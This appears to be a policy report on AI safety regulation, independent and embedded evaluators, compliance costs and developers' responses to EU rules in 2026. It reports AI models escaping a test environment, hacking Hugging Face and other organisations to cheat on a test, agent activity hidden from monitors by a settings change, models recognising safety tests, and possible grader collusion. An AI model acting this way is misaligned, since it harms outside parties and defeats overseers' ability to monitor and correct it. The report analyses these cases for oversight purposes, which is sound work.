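Governments can also ask outsiders to check a company's results. The Industrial Bio-Test fraud showed how badly this can go when the company being checked is the tester's customer. An experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, provides much better evidence than a single scandal of how much of the problem comes from the way companies hire and pay their auditors.

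Highly polluting plants in Gujarat have to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants for two years. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made several changes at once:

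- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat some of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot). Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

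The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was breaking the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one. The plants then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, with the largest cuts among the worst polluters.

Because the researchers made all the changes at once, it is unknown how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the fee. The repeat measurements may have mattered just as much, and they are the hardest part to copy in AI. Repeating a test would not have exposed Volkswagen, whose cars detected the official procedure, and it may not expose a model that detects when it is being tested.

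AI rules still mostly resemble Gujarat's old system. The Code lets a developer find its own external evaluators. Illinois will require large developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance with the law (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, GovAI, 2026). A developer will therefore hire its own auditor to check whether it has followed a framework it wrote itself.

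### Evaluators inside the companies

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested AI models through the same kind of interface that customers use. Some now work inside the companies. In March 2026, one employee of the safety organisation METR spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get around the systems that monitor its internal AI agents. In July and August, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

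Anthropic made the arrangement more permanent in October, giving six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the company cannot veto their published conclusions but can require some redactions. METR's earlier terms were weaker, since Anthropic could have blocked or cut any part of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), although it made no redactions.

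Anthropic later removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from another assessment. METR was still free to disclose the removal and whether its conclusions depended on the missing evidence. Charnock and colleagues recommend the same right for all embedded evaluators, along with detailed public reports at least every three months.

OpenAI followed in mid-November, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

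#### Where their money comes from

These evaluators mostly do not depend on fees the way Gujarat's auditors did. In August, METR announced it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months for work such as risk assessments, incident investigations and studies of what AI systems can do on their own. In 2025 it said it had taken no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it had used free model access and computing credits.

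Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* states that the nonprofit had carried out no paid evaluations as of early November 2026 and received no money from developers as organisations in 2025. But 32% of its revenue that year came from the personal wealth of Anthropic employees and another 6% from that of OpenAI employees. Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, has outside investors, which included Anthropic in 2025.

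Accenture's arrangement is closer to the old Gujarat system. The consulting firm will test Anthropic's models and safeguards from inside Anthropic, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges pooled or government funding would be better but says neither exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, so it has a second commercial relationship to protect.

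A month later, Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators need to be independent and should not hold equity in the developer they assess.

#### Whether they are independent

Critics think money is only part of the problem. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says flatly that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to decline the audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has.

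In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) points to the movement of staff and charitable money between AI companies, evaluators and their funders. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he objects that the employment check in AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard for independence, misses pending job offers, and that the standard cannot stop a developer from using future access as leverage. An evaluator who takes no fee may still soften a report to keep access.

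METR's published work counts somewhat against this. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That finding was probably unwelcome to Anthropic, but the stakes were fairly low because METR did not ask the company to stop anything. A harder test will come when an evaluator wants to publish something that could delay a release.

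### Whether buying evaluation funds safety research

A mandate might lead a developer to buy more outside evaluation. One argument for counting this as safety research is that evaluators have discovered previously unknown flaws. During the March pilot at Anthropic, METR found that changing a single software setting relabelled an agent's activity and hid it from the monitoring system. METR considered some of the vulnerabilities far from obvious without inside knowledge.

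Embedded evaluators could also take on open scientific questions. Charnock and colleagues want them to assess whether current alignment techniques will still work on the models that exist three, six and twelve months later, which no standard test can determine. They expect this work to require substantial experimental resources and people as skilled as senior alignment researchers.

Outsourced testing may add little to safety research. A customer usually buys a result about its own model, often from standard tests, and some of the knowledge stays private. If evaluators hire senior alignment researchers, those people leave other jobs, quite possibly in safety research.

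The evaluators' best-known research also doesn't depend on such purchases. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI models can do tasks relevant to AI research. METR did this original work using publicly available models and did not need a developer to commission it.

Whether outsourced testing counts as research depends on what each contract pays for. Accenture's planned work, which includes attacking models and testing safeguards, could be research or routine testing.

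METR and Transluce mainly get access from developers, while donors pay many of the researchers. A law that guaranteed this access could therefore produce more safety research without raising developers' research spending. The added research would not count as redirected spending, but it might be more valuable than much of the research that redirected spending would fund.

### What compliance costs a developer

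Most estimates of compliance costs come from arguments about whether regulation would slow American companies down. Claudia Wilson argued in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (2024) that safety testing costs too little relative to training to hold back innovation. The blogger Scott Alexander gave figures for this argument in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025).

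Alexander started with METR and Apollo Research, whose budgets he estimated at $5 million and $15 million a year. Allowing for higher salaries at a large company, he assumed testing would cost a developer $25 million, about 0.1% of a $25 billion training run. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staffing and delay would matter more than the tests themselves, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1%. He guessed that later rules, such as compulsory audits and chips that report their location, might add another 1%.

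Rohit Krishnan replied on Strange Loop Canon that nobody can separate compliance so neatly from the rest of a company. His main example is Facebook's large legal department. He also thinks that more compliance could put off the gifted young engineers AI companies want to hire, and that rules tend to grow, as they did in finance after 2008.

Alexander's 1% already includes a tenfold allowance for friction, so Krishnan needs to show that the allowance is too small, and he offers no measurement. But Alexander's multiplier is based on a few informal conversations. Figures from other industries are consistent with both views. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites an estimate that regulatory tasks account for 1.34% of the average American firm's labour costs. It also cites HSBC's estimate that the bank spent $750 million to $800 million a year complying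 with financial-crime rules, equal to a quarter of the operating budget of its American business.

Official cost estimates for the AI Act are less useful here. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that a high-risk AI system costing €170,000 would need €6,000 to €7,000 of compliance work, or about 4%. The assessment dealt with products such as recruitment software and predates the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

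The Code of Practice would cost a frontier developer far more money but probably a smaller percentage. Suppose a company assigned 40 people at $1 million each, paid outside evaluators $20 million and used 0.5% of a $10 billion computing budget. The total would be $110 million, or $260 million if the evaluations needed 2% of the computing budget. These inputs are invented, but they show that computing power could easily cost more than the paperwork.

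For safety research, which budget the money comes from matters much more than the total cost, which is the focus of the debate about China. The table compares Alexander's $250 million with the cost of his training run and with Anthropic's annual spending, estimated by doubling the figures for the first half of 2026.

| $250 million as a share of | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A training run, on Alexander's lower estimate | $25bn | 1% |
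| Anthropic's research and development | $19.5bn | 1.3% |
| Anthropic's computing for safety work, estimated from its 6% share | $640m–1.08bn | 23–39% |

Compliance costs that are a tiny share of a developer's total budget could take a quarter or more of its safety budget. The rules could therefore set back its safety research, as the sceptics argue, even though Alexander may well be right that they cost too little to slow the company down.

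### How far AI can take over compliance

O'Keefe and Frazier, writing for the Institute for Law and AI, argue that much of the cost of compliance will shrink through what they call automated compliance. AI agents could run standard evaluations, attack other models to find weaknesses, watch for security incidents, draft transparency reports, follow changes in the law and correspond with regulators. Complying with a given rule should then get cheaper as AI improves, even if nobody relaxes the rule.

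Some costs would remain. AI agents cannot physically guard a data centre, and some tests need human participants. If a law makes a developer wait six months before releasing a model's parameters, automation will not shorten the wait.

Suppose a developer has 100 safety researchers who spend 30% of their time on compliance. If agents took over four-fifths of that work, they would free the equivalent of 24 full-time researchers. This would remove a cause of displacement, but the company would still choose how to use the freed time. It could put the time into safety research, which would rise from the equivalent of 70 people to 94, or it could move 24 people to capability research or leave their posts empty when they quit.

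Automation would also make the least expensive responses to a mandate cheaper. In the earlier hypothetical example of a company with a €20 billion turnover, developing a better test in-house saved €60 million over four models compared with buying standard tests. If automation cut the price of standard tests from €10 million to €1 million per model, that advantage would fall to €24 million. Agents could also reduce the €100 million cost of the in-house research, and if they cut it by more than 36%, the advantage would exceed the original €60 million.

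AI agents are least able to judge whether evidence about a model is meaningful. METR and Redwood had so much material to analyze at OpenAI that they had to give much of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to check whether the models that grade another model during training might collude with it. A company that automated its safety tests with its own models would need to address the risk of collusion convincingly, and working out how to do that is a research problem.

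O'Keefe and Frazier propose what they call an automatability trigger, under which a rule would take effect only once an official had found that a tool could do the compliance work cheaply and accurately. In their example, a rule for models that could help someone engineer a pathogen, the tool must wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless models, miss no more than 1% of dangerous ones and cost at most $10,000 per evaluation. They accept that the danger might arise before such a tool exists.

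Such a rule could not force a developer to invent a test, because it would apply only after a good one existed. O'Keefe and Frazier expect a guaranteed market to encourage companies to build the test, and some of that work would be real safety research. Specialist testing firms would gain the most from that market. A frontier developer that wanted to stay unregulated would have a reason not to build the test, since the law would bind it a month after the official approved one.

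## How developers have responded to the EU rules so far

The EU's duties for systemic-risk models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Over that period, most of the large American developers signed the Code of Practice, and several expanded their safety frameworks in ways that match it. Safety research that a developer began because of the law is much harder to find. In the summer and autumn of 2026, developers also faced lawsuits, American export orders and the consequences of AI agents hacking outside organisations, so they had other reasons to change what they were doing.

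### Who signed the Code of Practice

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties took effect, that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral have signed the full code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Chinese developers have not signed, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

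The list has since shrunk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) named 27 signatories as of December 2025, while the European Commission listed 21 in September 2026. Eight companies, none of them a frontier developer, had dropped off, and two had joined.

The law clearly caused companies to sign the Code, but a signature is weak evidence that a company changed anything. Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Those benefits appeal most to a company that already follows most of the Code. We can't infer much from Meta's refusal to sign either, because the Act binds Meta anyway.

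### Revised safety frameworks

Developers began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily in 2023. Most of these frameworks focus on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models acting on their own, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In 2025, several developers added sections on harmful manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) and models that copy themselves.

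At least two revisions to developers' safety policies closely match the Code. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on how much they disclose, notes that Google's latest framework mentions harmful manipulation, one of the four risks the Code requires developers to address. Henry Papadatos pointed out in 2025 that Meta's policy left out loss of control, but by summer 2026 the Future of Life Institute credited Meta with provisions on it.

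These additions are probably the best evidence so far that the rules changed what developers do. They filled gaps that the Code had made obvious, and they came during or after its drafting. But California's law took effect in January 2026, and models were becoming more capable throughout the period, so the EU rules may be only part of the reason. Any European influence on Meta must have come from the Act itself or from the Code's effect on how the Commission interprets the Act.

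Adding a section to a framework leads to research only if the developer then has to work out how to measure the new risk. That seems more likely for manipulation than for biological knowledge, because testing for manipulation requires measuring how a long conversation changes someone's beliefs, which can't be done with a fixed set of questions.

### The Summer 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute published the latest edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. Seven experts graded nine developers in six areas, using 37 indicators. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, two months before enforcement began, so the grades cover only how developers behaved before enforcement.

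| Developer | Code of Practice | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | Signed | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Signed (Google) | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | Refused | D | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | Not signed | D | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not signed | D− | D− | D− | F |
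| xAI | Safety chapter only | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Signed | Not graded | F | F | F |

The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Some of these frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules on who makes decisions. xAI, for example, had no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to the decision to release a model. OpenAI's leaders could override its Safety Advisory Group, and it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

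All five developers scored higher for their frameworks than for existential safety, the area that includes technical safety research. We would expect this if the approaching deadlines had led developers to produce documents faster than research. But the gap is only suggestive, because the existential safety grade also covers a company's strategy and internal monitoring, and reviewers may have marked that area more harshly.

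The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some made pausing depend on what competitors did. This counts against the argument, which Anthropic made in support of California's law, that legal duties stop companies from rolling back their commitments. By June 2026, the EU's duties had applied for ten months and California's law for five, but neither seems to have prevented these changes, perhaps because both let developers revise their own frameworks.

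Weaker pledges may also reduce research into safeguards. A company that has promised to stop until it has a better safeguard needs to develop that safeguard quickly. If the promise depends on competitors stopping too, the company can carry on with the safeguards it has.

#### Mistral's last place

Mistral signed the whole Code and scored 0.33 out of 4.3, the lowest of the nine companies. The reviewers advised it to publish a full safety framework and wrote that its leaders consistently played down the risks of frontier AI. If signing led to a serious safety effort, Mistral should have scored higher than companies that had promised nothing.

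Secrecy may explain part of the result, because the Code requires little publication and the AI Office may have received documents that the reviewers never saw. Mistral also did not return the institute's survey. This edition was the first to grade Mistral, so there are no earlier grades to show whether its performance changed after it signed the Code.

#### The publisher's interest

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for AI regulation, and this affects what it measures. One indicator is whether a company signed the Code, so signatories get some credit whatever they did afterwards. Another is how a company engages with proposals for safety regulation. The institute's views don't explain why the panel gave its lowest grade to a European company that signed the Code in full, since that result doesn't make the EU's approach look effective.

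### Signatories compared with non-signatories

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, signatories of the Code scored an average of 11.2 points higher than the five non-signatories. Most of the difference came from "downstream" disclosures about what happens to a model after its release. The researchers did not attribute much of the difference to the Code, which came out midway through their work and before the Commission could impose penalties. They thought the policy had so far had minimal impact on corporate transparency.

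The safety index shows a similar pattern, with the four full signatories averaging 1.82 and the four developers that signed nothing averaging 0.89. However, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind raise the signatories' average, and they were already ahead in the winter edition. It is fairer to compare how much each group's scores changed between the two editions, using the standard American grade values (C is 2.0, D is 1.0 and so on).

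Between the winter and summer editions, the grades of the three full signatories graded in both fell by an average of 0.1 points, while those of the non-signatories fell by 0.25. If xAI counts as a signatory because it accepted the safety chapter, the signatories' average fall becomes 0.33 points, and they do slightly worse than the others. Meta, which had refused to sign, was the only developer whose grade rose.

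With so few companies, these differences mean very little. The comparison also can't show the effect of the Act itself, because signatories and non-signatories that sell in the EU have the same duties under it. At best, it can show what the Code adds.

### Job postings

Hiring could reveal a response that safety frameworks do not. A developer that treated the mandate as paperwork would advertise more policy, legal and assurance posts but no more safety research posts, whereas one that redirected its research in response would advertise more of both.

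In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) analysed the open roles at leading developers in early March 2026. The biggest change was in sales-related roles, which rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's postings and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's over the year in which the EU's duties began. Research made up only 12% of the open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. They did not separate safety research from other research or count compliance posts.

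The number of relevant job listings is also small. OpenAI had 21 listings for designing its own chips, which Denain and Hutcheson put at 3% of its total. That implies about 700 listings, of which roughly 50 were in research. If a fifth of those were in safety, there would be ten safety research listings, and a rise to 12 after a new law could easily be chance. One listing may also lead to ten hires or none.

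Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job postings, updated on 25 November 2026. Researchers could use it to count safety and compliance posts before and after each August, but they would have to read the job descriptions because developers also advertise safety work under names such as preparedness, red teaming and trust and safety. The archive does not cover Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI. For Google DeepMind and xAI, Denain and Hutcheson highlighted robotics, smart glasses and data labelling, which have no obvious connection with the EU's rules.

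Journalists covering safety hiring in 2026 gave a different explanation. According to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026), AI companies were trying to strengthen their safety teams as their models became more powerful. OpenAI was offering $295,000 to $445,000 a year for a researcher on biological and chemical risks. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s job ads read like a threat assessment* adds that companies were doing this while the United States still had no comprehensive AI safety law. California and the EU did have binding rules by then, so developers faced some legal pressure. Still, a company that fears its model could help someone build a weapon has good reason to hire such a researcher even if no law requires it.

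### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office had already held compliance dialogues with developers for a year when enforcement began, which made the change less abrupt. The European Commission wrote that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". Developers may therefore have made some of their changes months before the Commission could fine them.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers. Mätzler described the Office's approach until then as very cooperative. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their safety duties under Article 55.

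Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release. Some developers received no request because the Office was already in close contact with them. It also asked more than 30 companies how they were complying with copyright rules.

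Most of these questions concern security and established procedures. A developer could answer them all without mentioning its research programme, and none of those Virkkunen described was about how much money, staff or computing power went to safety.

Of the questions in the Commission's letter, the one about outside evaluators is the most likely to have had an effect. Within three months, Anthropic and OpenAI had both announced that evaluators would work inside their companies. But METR had already run a pilot at Anthropic in March, so the idea did not come from the letter.

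#### How many people enforce the rules

The Office's capacity limits how much pressure it can put on developers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put its evaluation unit at 36 people. According to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández), Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. The safety unit therefore has little more than one official for each of the roughly 33 models in Prović's 2025 estimate.

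According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain considered the planned staffing inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, also noted criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

The Office has help from a panel of 60 independent experts, a lead scientific adviser from Oxford and a secure channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The whistleblower channel may be the most important for research, because a developer's own staff are most likely to know that an impressive-looking test is worthless.

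### The escaped agents and the first investigations

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment. Stan reported that they used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test they were taking. Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

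Both companies voluntarily gave the Commission documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the story. The Commission followed up in November, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the developers had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

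Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies. Four months after gaining its powers, it had not announced a finding against either company.

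#### Whether the Act covers testing

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the agents escaped during testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such activity, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which recounts Euronews' reporting. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing, but argued that they become enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

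This dispute could greatly affect research. If the Commission's interpretation holds, a developer has a legal reason to find out how to contain a capable agent before testing one. Current containment methods evidently fail sometimes, so part of that work would be research. If Scannell is right, any pressure to improve containment before the model goes on sale must come from something other than the EU rules.

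The incidents also show that a year of binding duties had not produced adequate containment at two of the best-resourced developers. In October, Virkkunen said competition was so fierce that companies did not seem to devote enough time and resources to testing their models, according to Noovo Info's *L’UE s’inquiète d’une course à l’IA au détriment de la sécurité* (2026). As the official in charge of enforcement, she has an interest in stressing the problem, but she would also have had good reason to mention any evidence that the rules had already shifted developers' resources.

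### Other pressures on developers

A developer whose agent has just hacked another company will want to prevent a repeat, even if no law requires it. If OpenAI expanded its containment work in August 2026, the Hugging Face incident would explain this at least as well as the start of enforcement a few days later. The two causes are also hard to separate because the incidents prompted many of the Commission's questions.

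In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, according to Bot Mutiny. A legal nonprofit sued OpenAI, arguing that the Hugging Face breach violated California's computer crime law. OpenAI called the suit completely without merit.

Families have also brought a growing number of wrongful-death claims against OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves. These cases give developers a strong reason to work on how models respond to vulnerable people. Much of that work will be safety engineering, but little of it relates to the EU's four compulsory risks.

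Customers may also influence what developers research. Anthropic and OpenAI are hiring technical staff to help businesses adopt AI, and these staff will meet clients who want to know whether an agent could damage their systems. This pressure should grow as sales to businesses grow. It probably favours work on reliability and security over research on rare catastrophes, as Trout's argument about competition suggests.

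### The American order against Fable 5

In spring 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and wrote working exploits for them without human guidance. In June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards. Within days, the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive ordering the company to suspend Fable 5, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol.

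This was a much stronger intervention than anything the EU had done by December. It almost immediately stopped a leading developer from selling a new product, and the developer lost revenue each week the suspension lasted. Such losses give a company a far more pressing reason to satisfy officials than a possible fine in a year or two.

But how a company satisfies such an order depends on what officials want. Export controls mainly govern who can obtain a product. If the company only has to check customers' identities or keep the model from certain users, it needs lawyers and engineers but not new science. If officials will accept a public release only once skilled attackers can no longer misuse the model, the order works more like the car exhaust limits, and the company may have to invent better safeguards.

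Anthropic's releases since then fit the first possibility somewhat better. In November it launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to the public, while organisations working in those fields can apply to use Mythos. Anthropic was already taking this approach before the order, with safeguards on Fable 5 and restrictions on Mythos.

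Anthropic may still have improved the safeguards considerably between June and November. The best evidence would be a test of how well each version of Fable resists the same skilled attackers, and an account of how engineers achieved any gain.

The order makes the effect of the EU's rules much harder to measure. It affected the only developer that has published safety's share of its research computing, a month before the company measured that share. The July figure of 6% may therefore include work that the order prompted.

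### Anthropic's new interpretability priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it would focus less on fully explaining how neural networks work and more on safety research that could produce benefits within 18 months (Jack Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team had found it difficult to obtain a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but had made more progress in translating a model's internal activity into text. Tools that do this already formed the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use, although they were not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

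The timing of the announcement might suggest that it was a response to the EU. Anthropic made it four months after enforcement began and a few weeks after the Commission asked the company whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. A tool that reads a model's internal activity would help answer that question.

However, the reasons Lindsey gave were about which methods work and how soon they could be useful. The change also began earlier. Anthropic had already trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text, and was increasingly using its methods to detect unsafe behaviour or dishonest reasoning in real models. Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind had made a similar change by late 2025, described in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Nanda was influenced partly by Anthropic's work on how Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised safety tests.

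The two competing teams reached similar conclusions months before the Commission could fine anyone, and the simplest explanation is that both learned the same scientific lesson. The EU's duties already applied to both companies in late 2025, so the law could have had some influence. But nothing in the Code requires interpretability research, so the law is unlikely to be the main cause.

The change would not count as redirection even if the law had caused it, because the team was doing safety research before and after. It might still affect how much that research achieves. Monitors that work next year may prevent harm, but a fuller understanding of neural networks might have solved problems that monitors cannot. Power's concern about audits applies here in a milder form, since a regulator that keeps asking for monitoring results could make it harder for the team to return to the slower work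 of understanding the networks.

### How to separate the law from other causes

After four months of enforcement, the public record shows that developers have signed a code, expanded their frameworks and received questions from the Commission, but not whether the share of research going to safety has risen. Many research projects take longer than four months to plan and staff, and the only developer with a published share has measured it for a single week.

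Repeating that measurement in July 2027 would help but would not isolate the effect of the EU rules, because any rise could also come from the 2026 incidents, the export order or the New York and Illinois laws that take effect in January.

Comparing research topics could help separate the effects of the EU's rules from those of the incidents and the export order. The incidents gave developers strong reasons to study containment and monitoring, and the export order gave them reasons to prevent misuse by hackers. Neither put much pressure on them to study harmful manipulation, which the Code requires them to do. If developers that had paid little attention to manipulation began substantial research on measuring it after August 2025, the EU's rules would be a more convincing explanation than the incidents. Growth in only containment and cybersecurity research would be better explained by the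 incidents and the export order.

The Commission may soon have better evidence than the public. Its November question about how OpenAI and Anthropic changed their practices should produce dated accounts of what each company did and why. Companies have an incentive to present changes they had already planned as responses to the regulator, so the Commission would need internal documents to check the answers. Uuk also describes an open letter asking EU leaders to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about their evaluation results and use of computing power. If those checks broke down computing power by purpose, regulators could measure how far research had been redirected, which they cannot do now.

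## Requiring or subsidising safety research directly

Testing and documentation duties leave each developer to decide whether research is the best way to comply. A government could instead require a minimum amount of safety research, or pay for it. Measure 8.2 of the EU's Code of Practice includes a duty to allocate resources but sets no amount. A fixed minimum would make it much clearer what developers must do, although regulators would have to decide which work counts.

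### Proposed minimum shares

In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and their co-authors called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's safety work used about 6% of its research computing in July 2026, so a third would be more than five times that share. The comparison is rough because "ethical use" covers more than safety research, and budgets cover salaries as well as computing.

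The AI Futures Project would set minimums for computing power rather than spending. Developers would eventually have to use 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. That would leave 5% for capability research, so safety would take five-sixths of research computing. The group wants to slow AI development as well as fund safety.

One proposal would start by requiring companies to devote about 5% of their computing power to safety research, a share low enough that little would be lost if they used it all for capability research. Officials would adjust the publication rules until the work seemed to improve safety, and then raise the minimum. Companies could also comply by donating computing power to safety nonprofits. A 5% minimum would probably have required more of Anthropic in July, when safety work used roughly 4% of its total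 computing power.

The AI Futures Project would prefer a legal limit on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, with outside assessors judging each company. But it admits that companies could meet such a limit by controlling near-term risks, without doing much long-term alignment research. A minimum research share would fill that gap. Officials would also find it harder to use against a company they disliked, because the same percentage would apply to every company.

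The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes that once automated AI research passes a risk threshold, the government should offer companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into either safety work or serving users. If companies mostly chose to serve users, the incentives would slow capability research without adding much safety research.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI has already tried a voluntary minimum for safety research. In July 2023, it set up its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members left.

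*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team promised this 20% never received close to that amount. The article relies on about six unnamed people familiar with the team's work, who said that OpenAI reviewed computing budgets every quarter and that its leaders routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between reviews. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly after resigning that it had sometimes struggled for computing power. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent* summarises a New Yorker investigation that put the team's share at 1% to 2%.

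The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the final year. The four years run until July 2027, so under the last interpretation OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing and still claimed to be on schedule. The wording tied the promise to the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If the company's total doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be 2.5% of the total three years later.

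A law could fix these defects by defining the minimum as a share of current computing power and checking it every quarter. A legal minimum could also help safety researchers in internal arguments, because a research director would not need a powerful ally to get the chips. Kahn's sources said the team lost its only effective advocate when Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, stopped working there after a failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman.

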